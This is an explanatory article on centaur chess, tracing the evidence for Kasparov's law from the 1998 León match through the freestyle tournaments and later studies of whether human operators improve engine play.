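# Centaur chess and Kasparov's law: what human and computer chess teams show about working with AI

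## What is centaur chess, and how did it begin?

Centaur chess is chess in which the players may consult chess programs during the game. A centaur is a team of one or more people and one or more programs in which the people make the final decision on each move. Garry Kasparov, world champion since 1985, launched centaur chess in 1998 under the name "advanced chess", a year after he lost a match to an IBM computer.

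The idea has spread well beyond chess, mostly because of a claim that Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, drew from a 2005 online tournament. The claim, now known as Kasparov's law, is that a good way of working with a machine matters more than the raw strength of the player or the machine. Smaller and odder events came before that tournament, most of them in the Spanish city of León.

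### Engines, ratings and teams

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. The engines of the 1990s worked by searching through possible moves. From the position on the board, the engine generates the legal moves, then the replies to each of them, then the replies to those, for as long as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each line by adding up the values of the pieces and of features such as an exposed king. It then works backwards, taking the option with the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is, and plays the move that comes out best for its side. Shortcuts let it skip lines that cannot change the result.

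The scale is roughly in pawns, with positive numbers favouring White. Wilkenfeld explains in *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* that a display of +0.46 means a small advantage for White. A display of −2.00 means a decisive advantage for Black.

Search of this kind is very good at tactics, the short forcing sequences in which one slip loses a piece. In the 1990s, it was much worse at plans whose benefits lay more moves ahead than the engine could search. Strong human players had roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, which is the basic argument for pairing them with engines.

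Engines and people both use stored knowledge at the start of a game. An opening book is a prepared set of opening moves that a player or engine follows before working out new ones. Similarly, a human player can search a database of past games to see what others tried in the same position and how it went.

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating *A* and player B has rating *B*, the expected score of player A per game is

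E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A player is expected to score 0.5 a game against an equally rated opponent and about 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. In June 1998, *The Week in Chess 188* (Crowther, 1998) listed Kasparov at 2825 and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov at 2740. The 85-point difference gives Kasparov an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.2125)), or about 0.62 a game, which is 3.7 points to 2.3 over six games. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from a pool of engines and a pool of people can't be compared unless the two pools have played each other.

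The operator is the person in a centaur who runs the engines, directs their analysis and chooses between their suggestions. Operating is, at least in principle, a separate skill from playing. It includes knowing which moves to have the engine examine, how long to wait, and when to overrule the answer.

A human–AI team shows augmentation when it does better than the human alone, and synergy when it does better than either the human or the AI alone. Suppose a player scores 40% against some field of opponents and an engine scores 60%. If the two score 55% as a team, they show augmentation without synergy, and anyone who cared only about results would use the engine alone. If they score 65%, they show synergy. People who cite centaur chess usually mean synergy, but much of the early evidence concerns only augmentation.

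### Before León

Others had the idea of human and computer chess teams before Kasparov. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested in *New Scientist* in 1972 that the brute-force powers of chess programs made possible a new kind of "consultation chess", in which a player would consult a machine about each move instead of other people. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, included computer-assisted chess tournaments in the 1984 novel *The Peace War*.

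Kasparov brought his fame to centaur chess, along with a grievance over his matches against Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer. He beat it 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match. IBM then closed the project, and Kasparov never got a third match.

Kasparov argued for working with the machines because computers are good at what humans are weak at, and vice versa. This led him to ask, "What if instead of human versus machine we played as partners?" The stated aim was the highest level of chess anyone had ever played. The engine would remove the blunders and leave the human free for strategy. The organisers also had a promotional aim, and displayed the players' screens so that an audience could watch grandmasters try out ideas.

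### Kasparov against Topalov, June 1998

The first advanced chess match took place in León from 9 to 13 June 1998. Kasparov and Topalov played six games, with an hour each per game. Each player could choose whether to use a PC with the engine Fritz 5, the database program ChessBase 7.0, and opening and endgame databases.

Accounts of the equipment differ a little. Crowther, reporting that week, described the two set-ups as identical. Kasparov remembered twelve years later that each player ran the software of his choice, and Hartston (1998), in the *Chess* column of *The Independent*, mentioned a second engine, Genius 7. The players had also agreed to consult the database of about a million past games only in games three and four, and to use engines without it in the other four, though Crowther's report does not mention this rule.

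Topalov won the first game, Kasparov won the second and fourth, and they drew the third, so Kasparov led 2½–1½. Topalov then won game five and they drew game six. White won every decisive game. The match was tied 3–3, so they played a blitz play-off. Each player won one five-minute game. They then played with four minutes for White and five for Black, drawing once before Kasparov won the next game and the match.

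The one-hour time limit affected the whole event, because time spent waiting for Fritz came off the player's clock. Crowther thought that Kasparov probably got into time trouble in game one because he overused the PC. On the second day Kasparov waited several minutes for the program to analyse a line, realised that it would never work the position out, and played a move by intuition. In game five he relied on the engine late in the game, and he would probably have drawn if he had played the position himself. Kasparov was the world's best player and had invented the format and prepared for it, but he was still learning how to use an engine under pressure.

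Some commentators were skeptical of advanced chess. Crowther doubted that it could be more than an interesting exhibition. In *Chess*, a mocking column in *The Independent*, Polhill (1998) called the match "utterly futile" and said the only decent chess came in the last play-off game, when neither player had time to use a computer.

### Did the engine level the players?

Kasparov later emphasized that the León match, played with computers, ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. He did not mention the play-off. He said the machine had "nullified" his advantage in calculating tactics.

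Giving two players of different strength the same engine plausibly improves both but helps the weaker one more. A player's strength can be treated as a mix of tactical accuracy, opening knowledge and strategic judgement. The engine raises both players to about the same level in tactics, and a shared database does something similar for their memory of the openings. The remaining gap between them comes from differences in judgement and in skill at using the machine.

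Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, described the same effect from experience. In ChessBase's *Kramnik on Advanced Chess and Fritz* (2002), he said he could normally beat a player rated 2600 without great difficulty, but that it was "already not so easy" if both had a computer. He said very top players are also better at calculation, but that this skill is less useful when they have a computer.

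The two scores are weak evidence, though. The Elo formula predicts that Kasparov would score about 2.5 points in the four rapid games and 3.7 in the six at León, but he scored 4 and 3. The rapid score was further from the prediction than the León score, so the contrast may be due as much to an unusually good result in May as to the effect of using Fritz in June.

Counting games leads to the same conclusion without ratings. Excluding the two draws, the two matches had eight decisive games, four in each, and Kasparov lost two of them, both in León. If the computers had made no difference and the losses had fallen at random, both would have come in León 6 times out of 28, or about one time in five, which is too likely to rule out chance. The conditions also differed, since each player had 25 minutes in the rapid games and an hour in León, some of which Kasparov used badly. Isolating the engine's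 effect would have taken many more games at the same time limit, with and without computers.

### León from 1999 to 2002

The event continued without Kasparov, who had fallen out with the organisers. Viswanathan Anand of India won it three times in a row and then lost to Kramnik.

| Year | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Six games, an hour each | Kasparov 3–3 Topalov; Kasparov won the play-off |
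| 1999 | Six games, up to two hours a game | Anand 5–1 Anatoly Karpov |
| 2000 | Knock-out, two-game matches | Anand beat Judit Polgar on tie-break, then Alexei Shirov 1½–½ |
| 2001 | Four-player knock-out, four-game matches, 20 minutes plus 15 seconds a move | Anand beat Peter Leko on tie-break, then Shirov 2½–1½ |
| 2002 | Six games, an hour each | Kramnik 3½–2½ Anand |

The 1999 result does not fit easily with the idea that computers even out differences between players. Anand and Karpov, a former world champion, both had computers, and Anand won 5–1. Crowther (1999), in *The Week in Chess 240*, did not find the result very surprising. Anand may have won because he was the better player by then, but he may also have been better at using the computer. Sportstar's *A likable champion* (2001) says he had used computers from a young age and studied the decimal changes in an engine's evaluations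 very closely. Karpov had no such reputation. When asked in 2001 for suggestions for the next year's event, Topalov jokingly asked the organisers to invite Karpov and Vasyl Ivanchuk, because neither made much use of computers.

Anand's games show how difficult it was to use the computer well. In 2001 he began by running two engines at once, Deep Fritz and Deep Junior, each on its own processor. He found it "too much information to process" and went back to Deep Fritz alone. In the first game of the final he reached a winning position but stopped using the computer too early, which allowed Shirov to draw. Kasparov had said after the 1998 match that a game of advanced chess is decided once someone gets a winning position. Anand's draw suggests that this was true only if the player kept checking moves with the computer. The faster time limit did not help either. Players consulted the computer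 for no more than 40 seconds at a time, and Sportstar wondered how this affected the quality of the chess.

By 2002 the games looked more like what a blunder-free format should produce, with Kramnik winning the third game and drawing the other five (Rediff, *Kramnik wins Advanced chess*, 2002). He told ChessBase he was surprised that there had not been six draws. He also found the format easier than normal chess because the player only has to find the right direction and the computer does the tactical work. That autumn Anand, who had come to his next match short of practice, complained in Sportstar's *It was very interesting and enjoyable* (2002) that advanced chess had been poor preparation because "your computer does some of the thinking for you".

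Kramnik said he played at a much higher level with a computer than without one, and he thought the help was "absolutely decisive" in games of an hour or less. When asked whether he could beat Fritz if he were allowed to use Fritz himself, he said there was no question about it, and that perhaps someone could arrange the experiment. That experiment would have tested for synergy, but no one ran it at León. Every game there was between two grandmasters, each with an engine except in the blitz play-offs, so no engine ever played alone.

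### From two grandmasters to open teams

Advanced chess at León did not last. Spectator interest was not growing even in 2001, and by June 2003 the organisers had stopped using computers. The experiment "might be over", according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003).

In the 2002 interview, ChessBase asked Kramnik about a giant internet qualifying event that would include amateurs, and he thought the idea made sense. Centaur chess came back in a different form in August 2004, when Ingo Althöfer and Timo Klaustermeyer held a blitz tournament in Germany under what they called freestyle rules. The name now also refers to an unrelated form of chess with shuffled starting positions. In 2005 a much larger series began on Playchess, ChessBase's online server, with prize money from the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi.

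In advanced chess, each side has one player, who decides every move and uses a computer supplied by the organisers and equal to the opponent's. Freestyle chess dropped nearly all of these rules. A team could be any mix of people, engines and databases, and could consult in any way it liked within the time limit. Entrants played remotely on their own hardware. Amateurs could enter on the same terms as grandmasters, as could engines with nobody choosing their moves.

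This allowed comparisons that had not been possible at León. A centaur could now play an unaided engine, the comparison needed to test for synergy. Amateurs with engines could play grandmasters with engines, so skill at using the machine could be distinguished from skill at chess. A team with modest computers could play one with a supercomputer. But two entrants might now differ in their people, hardware, software and working methods at once, and nobody could tell from the score of a game between them which difference had decided it.

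## Does Kasparov's law follow from the 2005 tournament?

The first PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament began on 28 May 2005 with a qualifier for players without chess titles. Forty-eight teams from 20 countries entered, and eleven advanced to an eight-round main tournament with grandmasters, international masters (the title one step below grandmaster) and the leading computer teams. The top eight of the 43 starters then played knock-out matches of four games each. Each side had 60 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. The winner received $10,000.

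ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that nearly everyone expected the winner to be Hydra, a chess supercomputer belonging to the tournament's sponsor. Two versions of Hydra played, and neither reached the last eight. The 16-processor machine played entirely by itself. The 32-processor machine had some human help, but its team had installed a new version two days before the event without fully testing it.

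| Entrant in the main tournament | Who was playing | Score out of 8 | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs with three PCs | 6½ | 1 |
| V_Dobrov | Grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov with computers | 5½ | 2 |
| Tank1 | Grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev with a computer | 5½ | 4 |
| Dieb Fritz | Four-processor server, no human help | 5 | 6 |
| Rentner2 | International master Jörg Blauert with a computer | 5 | 9 |
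| Ares01 | 32-processor Hydra with some human help | 4 | 16 |
| Zor_Champ | 16-processor Hydra, no human help | 3½ | 24 |
| Neverfail | Amateur Konstantin Orfenov with a borrowed PC | 3 | 27 |

Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Dieb Fritz, the only unaided engine left, lost to Kosyrev, who had a weaker computer. In one game Kosyrev steered towards an ending where the engine's bishop was stuck behind its own pawns. With four teams remaining, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) concluded that the most powerful chess-playing entity on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

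The other exception among the last eight was ZackS, an anonymous team that had won both the qualifier and the main tournament by a full point. There was a rumour that Kasparov was behind it. ZackS beat Blauert, then Kosyrev, and then Dobrov in the final, with one win and three draws. ZackS turned out to be Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire. Cramton had a US rating of 1685. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives Stephen's rating as 1398, while the winners' own account gives 1381. Some of their opponents were rated about 1000 points higher. Under the Elo formula, a player that much weaker would be expected to score about one point in 300 games without computers.

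### How the winners chose their moves

Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary computers, one of them borrowed from Cramton's father. One usually ran the engine Shredder 8, another Fritz 8 or Junior 7, and the slowest Junior 7. A typical decision went like this:

1. They picked candidate moves, usually three or fewer, from their own experience of similar positions or from the moves on which the engines agreed.
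2. They divided the candidates, with Stephen analysing some lines and Cramton others.
3. When either of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' verdicts, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.
4. They weighed those verdicts using what they knew about how each engine misjudged certain types of position.

They also said they could get past the horizon effect, which they considered the main weakness of most engines. An engine can't take account of anything beyond the moves it searches, but an operator can play a promising line forward on the board and start a new search from there, so the engine searches further along that line than it would have from the original position.

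The pair did much of their work before the games. Stephen had played over 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server, and they had a prepared opening repertoire and a database of past games. Their method worked less well in very complicated positions, where they ran out of time to resolve disagreements. Against Blauert, they nearly lost one game and, "after a little arguing", missed the best continuation in another.

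Their only win in the final shows both their preparation and their use of engines. They chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 16 they pushed a pawn, an idea he had found in a correspondence game several months earlier. By then they had gained two minutes on the clock, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes.

On move 23 nearly all the engines ranked 23.h3, a one-square pawn move, first. Cramton and Stephen instead played 23.Qe3, moving the queen towards the centre. Stephen reasoned that Black's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and that with the white queen on e3, Black would first have to move his own queen out of place. Dobrov moved his queen, White played h3 a move later, and Dobrov advanced a central pawn only after that. A few moves later Fritz 8 rated Black's position slightly better, but White went on to win.

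The pair clearly overruled their engines for a strategic reason, but that doesn't show 23.Qe3 was the better move. Stephen thought Black might already have been lost in practice by move 18. If so, his preparation at home mattered more to the result than how the pair used their engines during the game.

### Testing the two comparisons

Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had outdone a strong computer playing by itself. He found it more remarkable that the same combination had also outdone a strong human who had a machine but an "inferior process". The tournament supports these two claims to different degrees.

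The results support the comparison with a computer alone fairly well. ZackS finished three points ahead of the unaided Hydra and a point and a half ahead of Dieb Fritz. Kosyrev's win over Dieb Fritz also suggests that people could still improve an engine's play in 2005, although Kosyrev was not a weak player. The 32-processor Hydra's result can't be used for this comparison because it wasn't playing alone.

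But Orfenov was also an amateur with a machine, and he finished below the unaided Hydra. His result is weak evidence about amateurs in general, because he was using a PC borrowed from work that he had not had time to tune, and he was in a car crash on the second morning. It does show how much Kasparov's claim depends on the words "better process". If a weak human with a machine did worse than a computer alone, Kasparov would have to say that the process was not good enough.

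The comparison with strong humans rests mostly on one team, and the final is weak evidence. If two equally strong teams drew half their games, a given team would score at least 2½ out of 4 about 36% of the time. The 6½ out of 8 in the main tournament is also less striking than it looks, because in a field of 43 equal teams, the chance that at least one would score that much is better than one in three.

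However, luck is a poor explanation for ZackS's whole run. The team scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier, bringing its total to 12½ out of 15 before the knock-out matches. On the same assumptions, a given team would do that about once in 6,000 attempts. The qualifier was easier than a contest between equals, but ZackS then won three matches against titled opponents, so Cramton and Stephen were probably one of the best teams in the event.

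It is much harder to say why the winners won. They were "weak" at chess without computers, but they were expert operators who had probably practiced running engines more than most grandmasters had. Their strength came partly from opening knowledge, partly from familiarity with particular programs and partly from how they divided the work, and we can't tell from the tournament how much each contributed. No one recorded how the losing teams worked, and ChessBase found that most of the qualifiers did not want to reveal their methods. Kasparov gave no evidence that the grandmasters' process was worse apart from the fact that they lost, and if the winning process is better by definition, no result could contradict his claim.

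The quarter-finals also give little support to ChessBase's opposite conclusion, that titled players with computers were generally the strongest. Titled players and invited computer teams took about three-quarters of the places in the main tournament, so six titled teams among the eight quarter-finalists is about what we would expect from their share of the field alone.

### What Kasparov can say in reply

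The explanation by process had some basis before the result was known. Before the quarter-finals, Stephen told ChessBase that his main qualification was his experience with engine games, and that the team balanced database statistics with engine consultation. Someone who took him seriously could have predicted that ZackS would do well. Kasparov's wording in 2010 was also modest in one respect, since he wrote that the combination "was superior", describing what had happened in one tournament. A single case is enough to show that amateurs with engines *can* beat grandmasters with engines, which few people had expected.

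Kasparov's claim became broader as he repeated it. His book *Deep Thinking* (2017) retells the story in nearly the same words. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) reports that he also accepts in the book that engines will improve until the human partner adds nothing. Yet in an interview with Mols about the book, in *Adding Humanity to Smart Machines*, he called the weak human with the better process "far superior" to the strong human with the worse one. He said some people called this "Kasparov's Law" and that he was sure it held in all fields of human–machine cooperation. *Kasparov's Razor* (2017) quotes a speech from that year in which he said the combination "will be dominant".

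These statements are hard to reconcile without a condition that Kasparov left out. A team with a better process can beat a computer alone only while the person still has something to contribute. After that, it could still beat a human-computer team with a worse process if bad operators kept replacing good engine moves with worse ones, but the better process would then consist largely of leaving the engine alone.

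### The later freestyle tournaments

There were eight PAL/CSS events between 2005 and 2008. Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists the winners of the next few as Zor_Champ, by then a team using Hydra, in April 2006, followed by the Rajlich team, Xakru and Flying Saucers. The Rajlich team won again in June 2007. Its leader, Vasik Rajlich, wrote the engine Rybka, so his success fits the idea that knowing the machine matters. But he was also an international master, and his team usually included a grandmaster, so he is not an example of a weak human with a better process.

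ZackS did not repeat its win in any of these events. In June 2007 it scored 4 out of 8 and finished 54th of 112. A freestyle rating list published that July ranked it 33rd, with a rating of 2616 after 65 games. Rajlich was rated 2740, which gives ZackS an expected score of about a third of a point per game against him. ZackS's rating was still good for two amateurs. Their rivals may have caught up, or they may have played unusually well in 2005.

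The engines were also catching up. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the June 2007 freestyle tournament, reported in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) that about half the entrants let their engines play automatically. Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors with no human choosing its moves, won the main tournament with 6½ out of 8. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engines alone, and none of the grandmasters qualified.

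Mission Control came only sixth in the final, with 4 points from 9 games, and the top four places went to teams that Nickel described as centaurs. He gave an example of how they won in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007). The team Flyingfatman, led by the English IT expert Nick Carlin, drew Mission Control into a sharp opening and then played a relatively new move that took the engine out of its opening book. On move 24 Carlin's team began an attack that depended on giving up a rook for a knight six moves later, which was too far ahead for the engine to find in time. Two moves later, after calculating for 11 minutes, Mission Control detected the threat, and soon resigned.

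That game is better evidence of synergy than anything from León, because a centaur beat a powerful engine by exploiting a known weakness. But the final doesn't show that choosing each move by hand made the difference. The fourth-placed team, Klosterfrau, played only two of its nine games as a centaur, and Nickel credited its result to a strong opening book. Opponents also knew by then that Mission Control was an engine and could prepare for it, whereas Nickel had been unable to tell when playing it in the main tournament. People can strengthen a team by working between games, even if they then leave the engine to play.

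### Did centaurs play better moves?

Tournament results are noisy, so another approach is to evaluate the moves themselves, as Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, did in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS events, each covering at least 100 moves, with 849 performances by engines playing alone in 2005–2008. He evaluated the moves using Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine.

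Regan measured how often each player chose Stockfish's preferred move, and how much the player's moves lost on average by Stockfish's evaluation. He calculated the average loss both unadjusted and on a scale that gives less weight to errors in lopsided positions. The freestyle teams were far ahead on move-matching, with 8 of the top 10 performances and 85 of the top 100. They did slightly worse than the engines on both measures of error.

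The two results are compatible because a player can match Stockfish's moves more often and still lose more per move on average. For example, a player who matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the other 30 would lose an average of 0.03 pawns a move. A player who matches it on only 60 but loses 0.05 pawns on each of the other 40 would lose an average of 0.02.

Comparing several engines and playing the move they agree on would also tend to produce high agreement. High agreement is a sign of careful engine use, but a move chosen to trouble a particular opponent may count as a mismatch even if it wins the game. Regan used Rybka 3 as the judge in an earlier version of the study, but changed engines because many freestyle teams had used Rybka, which could have biased the result.

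Two further problems complicate reading the study as a comparison of centaurs and engines. The engines that did best on the error measures played in test matches with much longer thinking times than the freestyle events allowed. The freestyle group also covers the complete tournaments, including entrants like Mission Control that had no human choosing the moves. Regan's results suggest that freestyle play was of very high quality, but they don't isolate the human contribution or distinguish strong chess players from weak ones.

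### Does ordinary chess skill help a centaur?

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch tested that last point more directly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (2023). They identified 112 members of FIDE, the international chess federation, who had played in official centaur and engine tournaments up to 2017. They then collected the same people's ordinary tournament games to see whether a player's ordinary rating predicted results in both kinds of chess.

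Their model estimates the odds of a win compared with a draw, and separately the odds of a loss compared with a draw. For wins it has the form

ln(P(win) / P(draw)) = a + b × player's rating + c × opponent's rating + other factors

The other factors include colour, age and time limit. The rating coefficient b was 0.0048 in ordinary chess and 0.0001 in centaur chess. An extra 100 rating points therefore multiplies the odds of winning by 1.62 (e^0.48) in ordinary chess, but by only 1.01 in centaur chess.

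| Effect of 100 extra rating points | Ordinary chess (4,929 games) | Centaur chess (905 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a win rather than a draw | Up 62% | Up 1% |
| Odds of a loss rather than a draw | Down 33% | Down 9% |

The 1% effect is indistinguishable from zero. The 9% reduction in losses is statistically significant, so chess skill may have helped centaurs avoid defeat a little, but Krakowski and colleagues considered the effect negligible. In the centaur games for which they had engine ratings, a stronger engine did not predict results either.

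A separate rating based on a player's earlier centaur games did predict results. A typical difference in that rating (one standard deviation) raised the chance of winning by 7.6 percentage points, and the rating was unrelated to ordinary chess skill. Players who had used a greater number of different engines in the past also lost less often, and this measure of experience, unlike the rating, doesn't depend on having won before. The researchers could trace the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 winners of centaur and engine tournaments. Ten had studied computing or data science, and the six with official chess ratings averaged only 1994.

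Some people were consistently better than others at playing with engines, and they weren't especially likely to be strong chess players. The finding also held for 2005–2008 alone. It is the best evidence for the second half of Kasparov's law, and considerably better than the 2005 tournament.

The study falls short of supporting the law in other ways. It did not observe how anyone worked, so "process" remains a guess about what the good centaurs had in common. It also provides little evidence about people as weak at chess as Cramton and Stephen were in the year they won, since the centaur players in its 2005 sample had an average rating of 2462. And because it compared centaurs with other centaurs, it doesn't show whether any of them would have done better by letting the engine play alone.

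## When did human help stop improving the engines' play?

At tournament speed, centaurs probably still had a small advantage over engines in 2014, but by 2017 any advantage was too small to see in the results. *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, had already suggested that the turning point in freestyle chess might be approaching.

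### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The online server InfinityChess ran the Freestyle Battle from February to April 2014, with a prize fund of $20,000. Thirty invited players each played all the others, with 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. Before each round, they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically.

Nickel (2014), the tournament's director, counted 96 games between centaurs and engines in the first 18 of the 29 rounds in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*. The centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, so they led 53½–42½.

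That is a score of 55.7%, or a lead of about 40 Elo points. The lead is very uncertain with so few games, and a rough 95% interval runs from about zero to 84 points. The centaurs also had White in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, and weighting the colours equally cuts their lead to about 31 points. Twenty of their 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening, and that it almost vanished when they gained nothing there.

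Eleven rounds remained at that point. The Week in Chess' *Freestyle Battle 2014 (Games)* (2014) reports that a team led by Anson Williams of England won with 20½ points out of 29. It does not give a final total for centaurs against engines, and no other source seems to give one.

Nickel also broke the 96 games down by engine:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
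|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on unusually powerful machines, scored evenly against the centaurs. Against everything else, the centaurs scored 58%. Thirty games are too few to be sure, but fast hardware may already have made up for the lack of a human operator. The centaurs also had a hardware advantage in some games, since entrants usually had two PCs running for analysis, and part of their lead may have come from the second PC.

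### What operators added and what they cost

According to Nickel, an operator could still help by deciding how long to spend on each move, picking out the critical lines for deeper analysis, comparing several engines, and choosing between moves that an engine rated as equal. Centaurs were also better at choosing a promising strategy, often from the opening onwards.

Human players could also prepare for a particular opponent. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*, a profile of the 2014 runner-up, describes predictability as a weakness of computers. An automatic engine called Akhtar lost with the French Defence in round five, so Alcala prepared for the same opening before his own game against it.

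Human involvement hurt the team mostly by using up time and introducing mistakes. Operating the engines used up the centaur's clock, while an engine playing alone gained 15 seconds for every move and came out of its opening book with more time than it had started with. The lone engine could also use all of the opponent's thinking time to calculate replies, and nobody interrupted its analysis.

People also entered wrong moves. In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) listed 15 games, out of the tournament's 435, in which a blunder or accident changed the result or might have. Seven of the 15 involved mouse slips or wrongly entered moves.

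A game from round nine shows both how an operator could help and how easily he could miss the chance. Erdogan Günes, playing Black as a centaur, could have won with a queen check on move 34. Several engines rated the check as no better than a draw, and he traded pieces into a level ending instead. The win depended on a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. In tests after the game, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rank the check first, and Stockfish took three minutes.

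When the testers played the next few obvious moves on the board, Stockfish found the winning idea in only about half a minute. Cramton and Stephen had used the same trick against the horizon effect in 2005. It still worked nine years later, but the operator had to suspect this position was worth the effort, and Nickel thought Günes had too much faith in his engines.

### The Ultimate Challenge of 2017

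InfinityChess put up another $20,000 for its Ultimate Challenge in 2017. Very few of the 781 games had a winner. Juan Molina, who took part under the nickname Ozymandias, analysed the results on the TalkChess forum. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, he put the draw rate at 89% with most of the tournament over, up from about 67% in 2014.

Accounts differ on whether engines or centaurs did best because they use different measures. Two engines, Zor and Soloman, shared the top score, and a centaur called Thomas A. Anderson came third on tie-break. But Ozymandias, in *$20,000 ICUC*, ranked Soloman's performance only 17th after adjusting for the strength of its opponents and for accidents. Centaurs had the two best performances on his measure, although he called their lead over the best engines negligible.

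He also published a table of everyone's results after 20 rounds, with the clearest accidents corrected. Its centaur entries add up to 209½ points from 425 games, or 49.3%. Without two weak centaurs the figure is 50.6%, but it is hard to justify leaving them out while keeping weak engines. Games between two centaurs also pull the figure towards 50%, but the centaurs show no sign of a lead like the one in 2014.

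Thomas Zipproth, who maintained the Cerebellum opening book, wrote in Ozymandias's thread that most of the wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak players. He added that because so many games were drawn, mouse slips and lost connections would decide the standings unless players avoided them.

A game from an engine tournament that August shows how an opening book error works. Soloman's opponent followed its book to a position in which White had scored almost 82% in past games. The opponent's Stockfish then took over and still rated the position as exactly equal on move 18, but three moves later it gave White an advantage of 1.55 pawns. A person could have avoided this line by checking the statistics, but that work is done before the game.

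Patrik Schoupal, one of the most successful centaurs in the event, wrote in a statement posted to Ozymandias's thread that engines could now draw a game on their own and that "no longer a human is able to improve or suggest anything" the engines had not already found. He said he might stop playing. His testimony is fairly strong because he was good at the skill he now considered useless.

Other participants still saw a small edge for centaurs. Jef Kaan, who also played correspondence chess, said he did better as a centaur because he could use his own opening analysis and because Stockfish still had some positional flaws. At critical points he checked other engines' evaluations and picked an aggressive move that matched his intuition. Molina agreed that a centaur played better than an engine, but he thought the difference had become so small that the choice was more a matter of style. He looked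 at two games he believed Kaan had won and attributed at least one of them largely to the opponent's poor opening.

### A simple model of overruling an engine

A small model helps to explain how a useful operator can become useless without getting any worse. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the operator replaces the engine's move *n* times a game. Each override has a chance *p* of being an improvement, which gains *g* points on average. Otherwise it loses *l* points. Operating the engine also has a fixed cost of *c* points a game in lost time and slips. Then

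gain per game = n × [p × g − (1 − p) × l] − c

Suppose an operator overrides the engine four times a game, g and l are both 0.05, and c is 0.01, which is the average loss per game if one mouse slip every 50 games turns a draw into a loss. If 65% of the overrides are improvements, the operator adds 0.05 points a game. That is worth about 35 Elo points, close to the centaurs' lead in 2014. If only 50% are improvements, the operator loses 0.01 points a game. The operator breaks even at 52.5%.

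Stronger engines lower *p*, because the engine is right in more of the disagreements. They also lower *g*, because choosing the better move gains nothing if both moves lead to a draw against a strong opponent. With *g* and *l* at 0.01, an operator who is right 65% of the time adds 0.002 points a game. But a mouse slip can still lose half a point, which is why slips mattered so much in 2017.

A bad override can also lose more than a good one gains. If a bad override loses 0.10 and a good one gains 0.05, the operator has to be right about 67% of the time to break even.

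### Can a team learn whom to follow?

A good operator would overrule the engine only in positions where this was likely to help. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) used simulated teams to study how hard it is to recognise those positions. Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person rated about 1900, took the human role. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned chess only by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead.

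When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" chose between them. The researchers compared three kinds of manager:

- An expert manager was a strong version of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and chose the one it preferred.
- A trained manager was a neural network that saw the position but not the suggested moves. To train it, the researchers took positions where the partners disagreed, played the game out after each suggestion, and used the results to teach the network whom to follow.
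- An "oracle" could simulate how the partners and the opponent would continue. No real operator could do this, so it gives an idea of how much a team could gain from better choices.

Each team played 1,000 games against another version of Stockfish. With partners of nearly equal strength, the scores were as follows:

| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team with the expert manager | 48–50% |
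| Team with the trained manager | 54% |
| Team with the oracle | 80% |

All three managers produced synergy. Surprisingly, making the expert stronger hardly helped. The deepest-searching expert would have scored 94% if it had played its own moves, but its team scored only about 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert chose moves that would have been good if it had played the rest of the game itself, but that Maia and Leela often could not follow up. This fits the finding of Krakowski and colleagues that good centaur players need not be especially strong at chess.

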